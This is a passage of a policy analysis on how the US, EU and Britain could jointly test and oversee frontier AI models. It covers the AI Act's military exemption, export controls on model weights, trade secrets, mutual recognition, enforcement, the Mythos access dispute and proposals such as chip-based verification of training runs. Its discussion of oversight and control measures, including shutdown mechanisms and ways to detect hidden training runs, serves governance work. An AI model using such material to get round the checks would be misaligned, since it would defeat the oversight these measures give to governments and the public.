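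The EU's AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for military or security purposes. If a military system "is then used, even briefly, for civilian purposes, the AI Act applies", Emanuele Gambula of the legal research group Lexify told Tech Policy Press in *Europe's AI Act Leaves a Gap for Military AI Entering Civilian Life*. Less obviously, the exemption should also cover a ministry's purely military use of an ordinary office product. The European Commission's *Scope and objectives*, a set of answers for the public, describes the exemption as covering systems "exclusively designed" for military or security work, but the Act itself looks at how people sell and use a system.

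The national security exclusion may be narrower than it looks. *The AI Act National Security Exception*, from the Amsterdam law institute IViR, argues that the exclusion contradicts earlier EU case law and that a court could still narrow it. In 2020, for instance, the Court of Justice held that EU law applies when a government requires telecoms companies to keep or hand over customers' data, even for national security. IViR also notes that national security is hard to separate from public security, which the AI Act does cover. A counter-terrorism unit, for example, might use the same software for both.

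The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with more members than the EU, has a convention on AI that the United States, Britain and the EU all signed in September 2024. The convention offers only a limited basis for joint oversight, because it places its duties on governments and gives none of them the right to test a company's model. It also excludes national defence entirely and lets each party exempt activities that protect its national security, provided these comply with international law and respect democratic institutions.

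### One model sold to a bank, a police force and a defence ministry

Suppose the American developer sells its new model to three buyers in one EU country. A bank builds a tool on it to decide who gets a loan. A police force builds one to judge how reliable evidence is. The defence ministry uses the model only to plan military operations.

| | Main rules | Who supervises |
|---|---|---|
| The bank's tool | The AI Act's high-risk rules; data protection and banking law | National authorities, normally the financial supervisor |
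| The police tool | The AI Act's high-risk rules and its bans on some police methods; data protection law | A national authority, normally for data protection |
| The ministry's use | The law of armed conflict, national defence rules and the contract | The ministry, its government, courts and parliament |
| The underlying model | The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models | The AI Office |

The bank and the police force would each have to assess how their tool affects people's fundamental rights before using it. But the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk rules for such uses, including this duty, to 2 December 2027. A tool already on the market by then is exempt until someone significantly changes its design, although tools intended for public authorities, such as the police, must comply by August 2030 even without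 such a change.

Supervision changes if the developer sells a finished loan-scoring tool instead of just the model. Under the Omnibus, the AI Office alone supervises most systems that a company builds on its own model, so it would oversee the developer while national authorities oversaw the bank. The same division would apply to the police tool. American officials who want to discuss one model's effects in Europe may therefore need to talk to the AI Office, a banking supervisor and a data protection authority, none of which represents the defence ministry.

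*The Tactical Governance of Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (Persi Paoli and Afina, 2025) describes the rules that govern a defence ministry's purchase of AI. The UN Charter, the Geneva Conventions and export controls apply at the highest level. Procurement terms, military doctrine and operating procedures apply closer to daily work, and many of them shape what a supplier builds even though they are not legally binding. These working-level rules vary between countries, and governments harmonise them only as far as doing so brings a military advantage.

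The developer keeps its duties for the model it sells to the bank, even though it also sells that model to the ministry. The exclusion for military use mentions only "AI systems", meaning a model together with the interface and other parts that make it usable. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the exemption for scientific research in the same article covers "AI systems or AI models", so legislators evidently left models out of the military exclusion on purpose. The AI Office can therefore test the model for dangerous abilities, regardless of who else has bought it.

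The AI Office has a much weaker case for inspecting a special version that the developer trains only for defence ministries. The Act's wording still favours the AI Office, but the Act must not affect member states' powers over national security, and any government would invoke Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union to keep inspectors out. The AI Office would probably have to leave such a version uninspected, even if it shared a flaw with the civilian one.

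### Getting the model to European testers

European testers might need an export licence to examine an American model, depending on what they want to see, while American testers do not. The European Commission's August regulation lets it demand a model's weights. If US law controls those weights, sending them to Brussels is an export. Inviting the evaluators to California does not avoid the export rules, because showing controlled technology to a foreign person in the United States counts as a "deemed export".

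According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the outgoing Biden administration issued a general rule in January 2025 that placed export controls on the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and gave eighteen close allies preferential treatment. Only ten of those allies were EU members, but the EU's AI Office recruits from all 27 member states, so a Polish evaluator and a French one could have faced different rules for the same weights. The Trump administration rescinded the rule in May 2025, before its main obligations took effect, without replacing it.

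That leaves case-by-case orders such as the one in June 2026, which initially contained no exception for allied governments. Applying that order to people who only send prompts was legally doubtful, but handing over weights would be much closer to an ordinary export. If the Commission demanded weights while such an order was in force, the developer would have to refuse and risk a European fine, or comply and risk American criminal penalties. The AI Act contains no express exception for a company whose own government forbids disclosure.

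Nationality also affects who can work on the test. A Dutch scientist on loan to CAISI is a foreign person, as is a German safety researcher at the developer. The Commerce Department exempted Anthropic's foreign employees from its June order on Mythos 5 by letter, without asking Congress. It could issue similar letters in advance for the AI Office and the British institute, naming the staff, the models and the security conditions. In the meantime, Europeans can test a model through the developer's servers without holding the weights, but they could not independently examine its internal workings.

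### Sharing results that contain secrets

A good test report contains details the developer wants to hide from competitors, such as how its safeguards work and how to get round them. In the United States, the Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose a company's trade secrets without legal authority. The simplest solution is for the developer to agree in writing that all three testers may exchange what they learn, which can be a condition of a joint test. But a company can refuse, or agree to share only the favorable findings.

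In Europe, Article 78 of the AI Act also requires the Commission, and anyone else who applies the Act, to protect trade secrets, including source code. Recital 167 extends this protection to national security interests and classified information. Under Article 78, the Commission and member states may share confidential information with foreign regulators only if they have an arrangement with them that guarantees adequate confidentiality.

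A strict reading of "regulatory authorities" might bar the AI Office from sending its findings to CAISI or the British institute, even with a confidentiality arrangement. The British institute is not a regulator, and neither is CAISI's parent agency, NIST. Naming the whole Commerce Department as the partner would probably solve the problem for the United States, because the department regulates exports.

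When the AI Office inspects a system that a developer built on its own model, it may use the information it gathers only for the purposes of the AI Act. The US Commerce Department therefore could not count on getting those files for an export case. This restriction will frustrate American officials, but it gives companies a reason to answer European regulators' questions fully.

Oxford Law Blogs (2025) takes a harsher view of Article 78, arguing that trade secrecy claims can obstruct effective scrutiny and turn the Act into "symbolic compliance". It recommends giving regulators access on confidential but enforceable terms. The concern seems overstated for the AI Office, which can now demand source code and weights. It is more justified for foreign governments, outside researchers and the public, who have no such right and will see only what is left after redaction.

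Secrecy rules can also limit what the United States and Europe share. If a government weapons scientist compares the model's answers with secret information, the comparison may itself be secret. Since 2007, an agreement between the EU and the United States has governed how each must store and handle the other's classified documents. It does not oblige either to send any, so the agency that owns the secret still decides whether to share it. Nuclear weapons data is even harder to share, because the US Atomic Energy Act allows special sharing agreements with other nations and with defence alliances to which the United States belongs, and the EU is neither a nation nor such an alliance.

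The usual way around this is to share an unclassified summary, for example that the model gives real help with a particular kind of attack and that a particular safeguard stops it. The AI Office could use such a summary to decide what to test, but it would be a poor basis for a formal order because the developer has a right to answer the case against it. The Omnibus adds to the difficulty in cases about AI systems. It protects confidential documents when a company asks to see the file, but lets the AI Office disclose whatever is necessary to prove an infringement, so an American agency would hesitate to hand over a secret that might become evidence. It would be safer for the AI Office to reproduce the finding in its own test and rely on that result.

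### Accepting each other's findings

Under mutual recognition, one jurisdiction accepts another's tests or certificates as its own. A 1998 agreement between Europe and the United States lets designated American laboratories test certain products, such as telecoms equipment, against European rules, and lets European laboratories test against American rules. A manufacturer can then sell in both places without paying for two sets of tests, even though the rules differ.

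An agreement of this kind needs at least four things:

1. Both sides have legal requirements that the product must meet.
2. Both have bodies with the authority to assess it, and a way to remove bodies that do bad work.
3. Each side has enough evidence of the other's competence to trust the results.
4. The EU and the foreign government conclude a formal agreement that lists the products and bodies it covers.

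The American scheme fails the first requirement. Federal law sets no binding standard for frontier models, and both CAISI's tests and the White House's August framework are voluntary. CAISI can report that a model did well, but the report does not certify compliance with any binding standard. If the AI Office accepted such a report as proof that a developer had met its European duties, it would be exempting American companies from a law that still binds European ones.

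California's and New York's laws are binding, but they mostly concern disclosure, and neither requires a model to pass an independent test. A state also cannot bind the federal government to an agreement with the EU.

The AI Act provides for recognition of foreign assessment bodies only in its chapter on high-risk systems. *Article 39*, in the European Commission's text, allows bodies from a country that has an agreement with the EU to do the work of European ones if they meet the same requirements or ensure an equivalent level of compliance. Under *Recital 127*, the Commission should actively pursue such agreements. The Act has no comparable certificate for general-purpose models, which the AI Office evaluates itself or through experts it appoints. An American laboratory could therefore gain recognition to assess a facial recognition system built on a frontier model, but CAISI's tests of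 the model itself would remain outside the arrangement.

Even if Congress passed a testing law, joint oversight would still require the EU to amend the AI Act or create a new procedure. More modest cooperation is possible without these changes. The AI Office can treat a CAISI report as evidence, check the method, repeat the most important tests and have its few evaluators concentrate on what CAISI left out. It could also invite foreign specialists to serve as independent experts if they met its rules on independence and confidentiality. This would spare the developer some duplicate work, though it would still have to satisfy both the US and the EU.

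### Ordering the same fix

If the three testers agree that the model needs a stronger safeguard, the AI Office is the only one that can fine the developer for refusing to add it. CAISI and the British institute can only request it, although the Commerce Department may be able to stop exports until the developer complies.

The AI Act applies to any provider that puts a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. A developer outside the EU generally has to appoint a representative there, who keeps documents for the AI Office and answers its questions. This gives officials a contact in the EU, but the engineers, the model weights and most of the computers may still be in the United States.

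The Omnibus gives the AI Office stronger powers over systems that a developer builds on its own model, such as many chatbots. Inspectors can enter and seal business premises, copy records and question staff, with police help if necessary, but only at premises "located in the Union". A search of a Dublin sales office may turn up contracts and complaints, but probably not the training logs. The AI Office can also order the company to provide remote access to the system, and can impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover until it complies. For a company with €20 billion in annual turnover, that is about €2.7 million a day.

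The Commission can easily collect a fine if the company has European subsidiaries, bank accounts or customers who owe it payments. Otherwise, the Commission would need the help of American courts, which traditionally refuse to enforce another government's fines. The main pressure on developers is the prospect of losing the European market. Few would give up all their European customers to avoid a safeguard, but a developer that earned little in Europe might.

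An order also applies only in the jurisdiction that issued it. If the AI Office had the model withdrawn, the developer would have to stop supplying it in the EU but could keep selling it in Texas and using it in its own laboratory. The developer could also add the safeguard only for European accounts. For a hosted model, most companies would probably prefer one version for everyone, because running two costs money and an admitted flaw is hard to defend to American customers. But that is a commercial decision, and the AI Office cannot require it.

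The order also might not cover a copy that the defence ministry runs on its own machines. The ministry could argue under Article 4(2) that national authorities decide whether to install the fix. A joint fix therefore needs the cooperation of defence ministries, which took no part in the joint test.

### Britain

The EU treaties do not bind Britain, so its government does not have to divide AI oversight between a supranational office and national security agencies. The UK AI Security Institute can work directly with British intelligence specialists and can cooperate with CAISI more easily than the AI Office can. A 1958 agreement lets Britain and the United States share secret nuclear weapons data, and in 2024 the State Department exempted much defence trade with approved British and Australian organisations from arms-export licences. These arrangements did not protect British users in June,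 when the Commerce Department's letter covered every foreign country.

Britain, like the United States, is a foreign country to the EU, so British testers need a confidentiality arrangement before the AI Office can send them company secrets, and their results have no automatic standing under the AI Act. Britain and the EU have had an agreement on classified information since 2021, but their main trade agreement provides no general mutual recognition of product tests. Britain's institute, like its American counterpart, tests models by consent and issues no certificate that the EU could recognise. A British law requiring testing would therefore help joint oversight with the EU more than with the United States.

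Britain's closeness to American agencies limits what it can pass on as a go-between. If CAISI shares a classified finding with British officials, they normally need American permission before they show it to EU officials. In a joint test, all three parties should agree at the outset on a version of each finding that everyone may read.

### What an agreement could change

The obstacles differ greatly in how hard they are to remove.

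| Obstacle | Least demanding remedy |
|---|---|
| Trade secrets | The developer's consent, or a confidentiality arrangement |
| Export limits on European testers | A standing exemption from the Commerce Department |
| Most classified findings | Release by the agency that owns them, under existing agreements |
| Secret nuclear weapons data for the AI Office | A change to the US Atomic Energy Act |
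| No American power to order a fix | A new US statute |
| No recognition of American tests of models | A US testing law, a change to the AI Act and an agreement |
| No European inspection of American offices | The developer's consent; otherwise a treaty or US law |
| No AI Office authority over military use | A change to the EU treaties |

Officials could deal with the first three without a new statute. That would be enough for a joint test with shared results, after which each government would use its own powers. But the arrangement would be fragile, because a company can withdraw its consent and the Commerce Department can revoke an exemption as quickly as it granted one.

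*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) outlines a far more durable arrangement, in which an international agency would certify national systems of AI regulation. Countries without a certified system could not import the most advanced AI chips. This would require new treaties, as well as domestic laws for the agency to certify, and Belfield expects such institutions to take years or decades to set up.

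Changing the EU treaties to cover military AI would require all 27 members to agree and ratify, and governments that guard their defence powers have little reason to do so. Joint oversight may be possible without a treaty change. European legislators could state in the AI Act that a developer's duties for a general-purpose model continue when a defence ministry buys it. This would regulate the company rather than the army, and the 2020 case law offers some support for that distinction. Article 4(2) stops the EU from requiring defence ministries to report serious flaws and install urgent fixes, but they could still agree to do so among themselves and with the Pentagon.

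## Political obstacles to transatlantic coordination and the proposals to overcome them

Officials could remove several of the legal obstacles with a letter or a confidentiality arrangement, but only if their governments want joint oversight. The Trump administration prefers voluntary commitments and resists foreign rules for American companies. The EU has a binding law, but most of the leading developers it covers are American. Britain has no such law, so its testers depend on the access companies agree to give them.

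### What each side wants

At the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2026, President Trump called proposals for international oversight of AI a "globalist scheme" and refused to hold back an industry he expects to be "bigger than the industrial revolution" (Roytburg, 2026, *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*). The next day Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council that worries about control were no reason to pause AI's development or "to constrain it with new global governance structure". He said the administration wanted allies "to share in the benefits of this technology" (ABC News, 2026, *Tech leaders to UN*).

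The administration is more comfortable with control over AI companies when it holds the power itself. It forced Anthropic's models offline in June. In September Trump boasted on social media of his administration's "CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over AI companies, and then, a week after the UN speech, he signed the White House Accord with six of them. From Washington's perspective, an international regulator would give governments that host few AI companies a say over American ones.

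The EU's position is weaker because it has so few frontier AI developers. The US government can call a chief executive to a meeting the same day, but the European Commission has to rely mostly on its law and the size of its market. In the spring, it was pressing Anthropic for access to Mythos. Anthropic turned down a meeting with members of the European Parliament and the EU's cybersecurity agency, reportedly because the invitation came "at short notice". Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier then said that with the powers the AI Office would gain in August, "we will ensure to receive, if needed," access to the model, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*.

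The British foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, told the Security Council that the heads of the AI companies were warning governments not to rely on the companies to prevent disaster. "We cannot ignore them because they are right," he said. Britain will lead the G20 in 2027, and Miliband wants to use the presidency to seek a single set of global safety standards. Until then, British testers rely on good relations with the companies, which has worked well so far. heise online's *Anthropic opens Mythos* reports that the UK AI Security Institute had been allowed to test Mythos while the EU agency was still negotiating terms.

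### Trade pressure over European digital rules

The EU and the United States were fighting over two other European laws before enforcement of the AI Act began. The Digital Services Act covers illegal and harmful content online, and the Digital Markets Act restrains the largest platforms from abusing their position. In August 2025 Trump threatened new tariffs and limits on American chip exports against countries with digital taxes or rules like these. In December the Commission fined Elon Musk's platform X €120 million under the Digital Services Act. Within three weeks the US Trade Representative threatened fees and restrictions on European service companies, naming the French AI developer Mistral among them, and the State Department barred Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who championed the law, from entering the United States.

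Because the rules fall mainly on American companies, American officials conclude that Europe wrote them to target those companies. The Commission answers that the rules apply to any company of sufficient size, and that Europeans decide what is legal in Europe. Both descriptions are partly true. The largest platforms are mostly American, so even a neutral rule will affect American companies most, as will the AI Act's duties for the most capable models.

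The threat to chip exports matters most for AI, because European laboratories and data centres depend on American-designed chips. It gives the Commission a reason to hesitate before fining an American developer. It is hard to tell how far the threat has changed the Commission's behaviour. The Commission proposed delaying the AI Act's high-risk rules after American complaints, but European companies had also lobbied for a delay. Its powers over general-purpose models took effect on time in August 2026, and it first used one of them within weeks.

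Trade talks could also help. In July 2025 Trump and Commission President Ursula von der Leyen agreed on a trade framework at Turnberry, Scotland. The German Marshall Fund, a think tank on transatlantic relations, notes that the framework includes a commitment to pursue mutual recognition in cybersecurity. But linking safety to trade would let either side refuse to cooperate on safety until it gets its way on something unrelated. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick made a similar link in November 2025, when he told the EU to change its digital rules if it wanted a deal on steel and aluminium.

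### What the June shutdown changed in Europe

Europeans had worried about depending on American AI long before the US order in June took two Anthropic models offline, so the shutdown's influence is easy to overstate.

The dispute over Mythos began in April, when Anthropic gave selected partners a preview of the model. Mythos found vulnerabilities in systems that European banks and governments use, but no EU institution could see the findings. According to The Next Web, euro-area finance ministers, the European Central Bank and several member states demanded access. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported on 1 June that Anthropic had told the Commission at the end of May that it would let ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, join the programme through which selected organisations use Mythos to secure their software.

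Anthropic had only offered ENISA access to its Mythos model, although the German Marshall Fund calls this an agreement. A source told Agence Europe, in *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*, that the two sides had yet to settle the terms, including how to keep access secure on the European side. They were also discussing how much access Anthropic would have to EU systems when European bodies used the model. This is awkward for a cybersecurity agency, which would be showing a foreign company its weak points.

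The American order arrived less than two weeks after the offer. On 10 September Regnier confirmed that ENISA had received Mythos 5 and was testing it, according to The New Indian Express's *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). ENISA got access three months after the first partners, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026). Techzine reports that ENISA is allowed to use the model only for defence and did not get the newer Mythos 5.1.

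About 100 days passed between the offer and Regnier's announcement, and the worldwide shutdown of Mythos 5 accounts for at most 18 of them. According to Techzine, only approved American organisations could use Mythos 5 after the shutdown ended, and this restriction may explain part of the remaining delay. But negotiations over scope and security had started before the order and would have taken time anyway.

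ENISA got access to Mythos a few weeks after the AI Office gained its enforcement powers, so Regnier's threat may have helped. The threat cannot have been necessary in every case, because ENISA had already received OpenAI's latest models, including GPT-6 Astra. ENISA uses Mythos to find flaws in European software. This does not replace supervision by the AI Office, which has to find out whether Anthropic is meeting its legal duties.

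The German Marshall Fund reports that European and other allied governments had mixed reactions to the shutdown. Cyber experts were more united. Allied specialists joined Americans in signing the open letter against the restrictions, and leading figures called the order a self-inflicted harm that pushed allies away and weakened their shared defences. The Fund also found that trust between American and allied cyber experts survived because of years of joint operations and shared intelligence. Few of the allied experts seem to have concluded from the order that they should stop working with Americans.

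In June the DGSI, France's domestic intelligence agency, announced that it would replace the American company Palantir with a French one, ChapsVision, for processing large data sets. Germany's domestic intelligence agency, the Federal Office for the Protection of the Constitution, has also dropped Palantir. The German Marshall Fund sees both decisions as signs that Europe will move its security data to European systems while businesses continue to use American ones.

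The shutdown probably didn't cause these decisions, and the Fund does not claim that it did. The order covered two Anthropic models and none of Palantir's products, and an intelligence agency needs far longer than a few weeks to choose and test such a system. The DGSI adopted Palantir's software after the Paris attacks of November 2015, and French officials had talked for years about finding a domestic replacement. The Commission had also already proposed more money for technology in its next seven-year budget in July 2025, almost a year before Fable 5 was publicly known.

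The June shutdown's clearest effect was to strengthen the European argument about dependence on the United States. Officials who warned that Washington could cut off a model overnight could now cite an example. The Commission's July action plan on cybersecurity and AI promises structured ways to get secure access to advanced systems. The shutdown probably made that more urgent, although the dispute over Mythos would have been reason enough.

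On 25 June, an American restriction was still keeping Fable 5 offline worldwide. That day, Jacob Helberg, a US under secretary of state, spoke at a summit of Pax Silica, a US-led group of countries in the AI supply chain. He urged them to stop trying to control every layer of their own technology and to pursue "innovation sovereignty", meaning the ability to contribute to future breakthroughs. Prokerala's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026) quotes him as saying, "Governments should not approach AI primarily through the lens of restriction."

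### The September call for control

On 21 September the leaders of Norway and Finland, with others, published a one-page appeal for stronger oversight. The first list of signatories, in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), has von der Leyen for the European Commission and leaders or foreign ministers from 20 countries:

- **Europe:** Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway and Spain;
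- **elsewhere:** Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates.

The call had 21 signatories by the next day, when the Dutch government published the text, but the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026). Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, had said that week that he hoped to broker a global agreement through the G20, so Britain probably held back more because it preferred that forum than because it objected to the content.

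The signatories ask companies to adopt safety protocols that include "mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation", with enough access for qualified evaluators. They ask governments to coordinate their standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, make verification possible, and convene states when AI crosses a dangerous capability threshold.

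The signatories address the first request, for mandatory testing, to companies and do not say which government would punish a company for skipping the tests. Without someone able to impose that punishment, testing is not mandatory. Any government could pass a testing law at home, but in most countries it would cover few frontier developers beyond those that want to sell there. The proposed institution would convene governments after a threshold is crossed, but the text gives it no power to stop a training run or a release.

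No American official replied directly to the call. Trump spoke a day after it and Kratsios two days after, and both rejected the idea behind the third request. Trump also wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is". *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) contrasts this position even with that of the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping.

China stayed out too, for different reasons. Its UN ambassador, Fu Cong, warned against a "petty us-vs.-them clique" that would force countries to take sides, and praised open-source models as the alternative. An institution without the United States and China could still improve testing methods, but it could not verify much about the most capable models, because nearly all their developers work in those two countries.

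### From the G7 lunch to the Paris Declaration

The companies have asked for more international control than the American government will accept. In June, at about the time of the shutdown, G7 leaders had a working lunch at Evian, France, with the heads of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The German Marshall Fund reports that the three jointly called for a US-led coalition with binding safety rules for frontier AI. The coalition would also manage access to advanced models, keep chips from adversaries, and cooperate on intelligence and on countering cyberattacks and bioterrorism.

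All three companies would gain from this plan, because one set of rules costs less to follow than several and chip controls hold back Chinese competitors. Their self-interest is a reason to read the details closely, but it doesn't make them wrong. At the Security Council in September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic again asked for common testing standards, and Sam Altman of OpenAI warned that "we could lose control of the future to AI".

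Five months after Evian, President Macron convened about 50 leaders, executives and researchers in Paris and by video. The resulting declaration, signed on 9 November, went further than the September call by including companies. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine countries as signatories: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and Britain. Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral and five other companies also signed. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the talks but that the United States did not sign, and neither did China, Google or Meta.

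Developers promised to build mechanisms for shutting down models "within their control, including during training and internal use". This commitment covers models before release, whereas most reporting rules start only when a model is released. Signatories also agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format and to put testing tools in a shared public repository. They promised less on incidents, recognising only the value of sharing information quickly and of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help".

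CeSIA, a French AI safety group, rightly complained that the declaration is weak. It contains no penalties, deadlines or common limit on acceptable risk. Developers need to support outside evaluation only "where appropriate", a phrase each company can interpret for itself. Still, Anthropic and OpenAI have made overlapping promises to the White House and to a group of allied governments. If both companies let the auditors they hire under the Accord share their findings with allied testers, those testers would learn something useful without the United States having to sign the declaration.

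### The proposals compared

Four kinds of proposal would go beyond declarations. The last, by Haydn Belfield of the University of Cambridge, is for four institutions, which the table lists separately.

| Proposal | Who must agree | Obstacle it removes | Obstacle it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transatlantic working group (German Marshall Fund) | The White House and the European Commission | No regular place to settle disputes over access | Each side can still act alone |
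| Recognition of allied tests (Microsoft) | Testing bodies, then legislators | Repeated tests and results that are hard to compare | The United States has no binding test to recognise |
| US-led coalition (AI company heads) | The US government and allies that make chips or chip-making machines; Congress for binding rules | Separate and conflicting controls | Allies still depend on Washington; China stays outside |
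| National regulation (Belfield) | Each legislature | Developers that no law covers | Rules differ between countries |
| International AI Agency (Belfield) | Many governments, by treaty | No neutral check on national regulators | No penalty for staying outside |
| Secure Chips Agreement (Belfield) | Countries that control the chip supply chain | Little reason for outsiders to join | Models that need fewer chips, or whose weights are public |
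| Allied public-private partnership (Belfield) | The United States, allies and the companies | Allies have no part in building frontier models | Governments would own what they regulate |

The German Marshall Fund's working group is the easiest proposal to adopt, since it needs no new statute. It would build on the cybersecurity recognition agreement promised at Turnberry and deal with export disputes before they disrupt service. The Fund argues that existing export control groups cannot do this, because they have too many members, decide by consensus and update their lists slowly. Russia, for example, belongs to the Wassenaar Arrangement, the main group for technology with military uses.

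A working group would not have stopped the June order, which went from a phone call to a global shutdown in about a day. It might have limited the damage if its members had agreed beforehand to exempt named allied agencies from emergency orders, or to warn them first. The Commerce Department later let some foreigners use Mythos 5 by letter, so an exemption is feasible, but a president could still ignore it. The cybersecurity agreement is also a weak basis if it covers only product security, because a model can be well protected against hackers and still help someone build a weapon.

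Microsoft wants governments to start with testing, by agreeing on compatible methods, standards of evidence and qualifications for evaluators, holding joint exercises, and recognising each other's assessments where the requirements are equivalent. They would also name national contacts for severe incidents, use the same fields in incident reports, and rehearse together. American and European law would have to change before recognition had legal force, but the contacts, shared report fields and rehearsals could start next month. A network of government testing bodies already exists. The United States, Britain and the EU helped to found it in 2024, so American officials could use it to take part in technical work that the Paris signatories want without signing their declaration.

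The coalition proposed by the company heads suits the administration's preference for groups that it leads, such as Pax Silica. But the proposal calls for binding rules, and the administration asks its own companies only for voluntary commitments. It could hardly lead a coalition that imposed stricter rules on everyone else. Allies would have bargaining power, though. The German Marshall Fund points out that no export control regime for frontier AI can work without countries such as Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, so if the Dutch government made its cooperation conditional on fair access to American models, Washington would have to take the request seriously.

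Belfield proposes using the same bargaining power more fully, by denying advanced chips to countries whose regulation the international agency has not certified. National regulators would require a risk assessment before a large training run, then stronger security, audits of data centres, and finally permission for release. To find secret training runs, an auditor could send cryptographic puzzles to randomly chosen chips. A chip that failed to return a solution in time might be busy with an undeclared run, but the auditor would not learn what it was computing.

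Belfield's fourth institution would bring frontier training into shared, heavily guarded facilities run by the United States, its allies and the companies. It is the only one of these proposals that gives Europeans a direct role in building the models. It would begin as a pilot and eventually absorb competing projects, so companies worth hundreds of billions of dollars would have to give up their independence in the most valuable part of their business.

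The scheme depends on chips remaining scarce and essential. Belfield's evidence for scarcity is good. Many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies, whereas each sensitive good in nuclear trade has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. Belfield assumes that chips will remain essential, but concedes that much better algorithms, or training spread across many small sites, would weaken the case. Public weights are a further problem, because a country shut out of the chip agreement could not easily train a frontier model but could download one and run it on the chips it already had.

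Only the working group and Microsoft's technical measures are compatible with what the Trump administration has said it will accept. The other proposals need an American law, a treaty or a change in White House policy. It therefore seems sensible to begin with the first two and design them so that stricter rules can follow, for example by using test methods that a future statute could make compulsory.

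### The case for building European capacity first

A sceptic could object that these proposals all leave Europe dependent on American developers. An American president could still quickly cut off a model, and trade officials could still demand weaker rules in return for access. On this view, Europe should first build its own developers, data centres and testing teams, and negotiate once it has something to withhold. A European developer would also be easier to oversee. Its offices and training logs would be inside the EU, where the AI Office's inspectors can enter the premises, and no foreign export order could stop them from examining its weights.

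The main obstacle to Europe developing its own frontier AI is cost. Belfield expected frontier training runs to cost billions and later tens of billions of dollars each, with total investment in the hundreds of billions by 2030. *A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe* (2026), written by independent experts, treats guaranteed access to frontier AI as crucial and considers both building European models and securing access to foreign ones. It concentrates on foreign models because a successful European project would be so expensive. The German Marshall Fund considers full technological sovereignty neither achievable nor a practical goal.

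Starting with a European project would also postpone oversight of the models that matter now. The project would take years to catch up, and during those years Europeans would be using American models that nobody had jointly tested.

Having a domestic AI developer to protect can also make a regulator more lenient. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy pushed to replace binding duties for foundation models with codes of conduct, partly to protect startups such as Mistral and Germany's Aleph Alpha. They failed, but the pressure would be greater if European governments had invested tens of billions of euros in a developer. The Commission would then have the same conflict of interest that it now sees in the US government.

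The sceptic's argument is much stronger for some uses than for others. The experts' strategy excludes military AI, where dependence is most dangerous because an ally could lose access to a model in the middle of an operation. A defence ministry doesn't need the best model for every task. It can keep a weaker one on its own machines, from Mistral or a developer that publishes its weights, and practise switching to it. Testing capacity is cheaper still, since a few hundred more evaluators at the AI Office would cost a small fraction of one frontier training run. They would be useful whether or not Washington cooperates, and CAISI would have more reason to share its work with a partner that had its own findings to offer.
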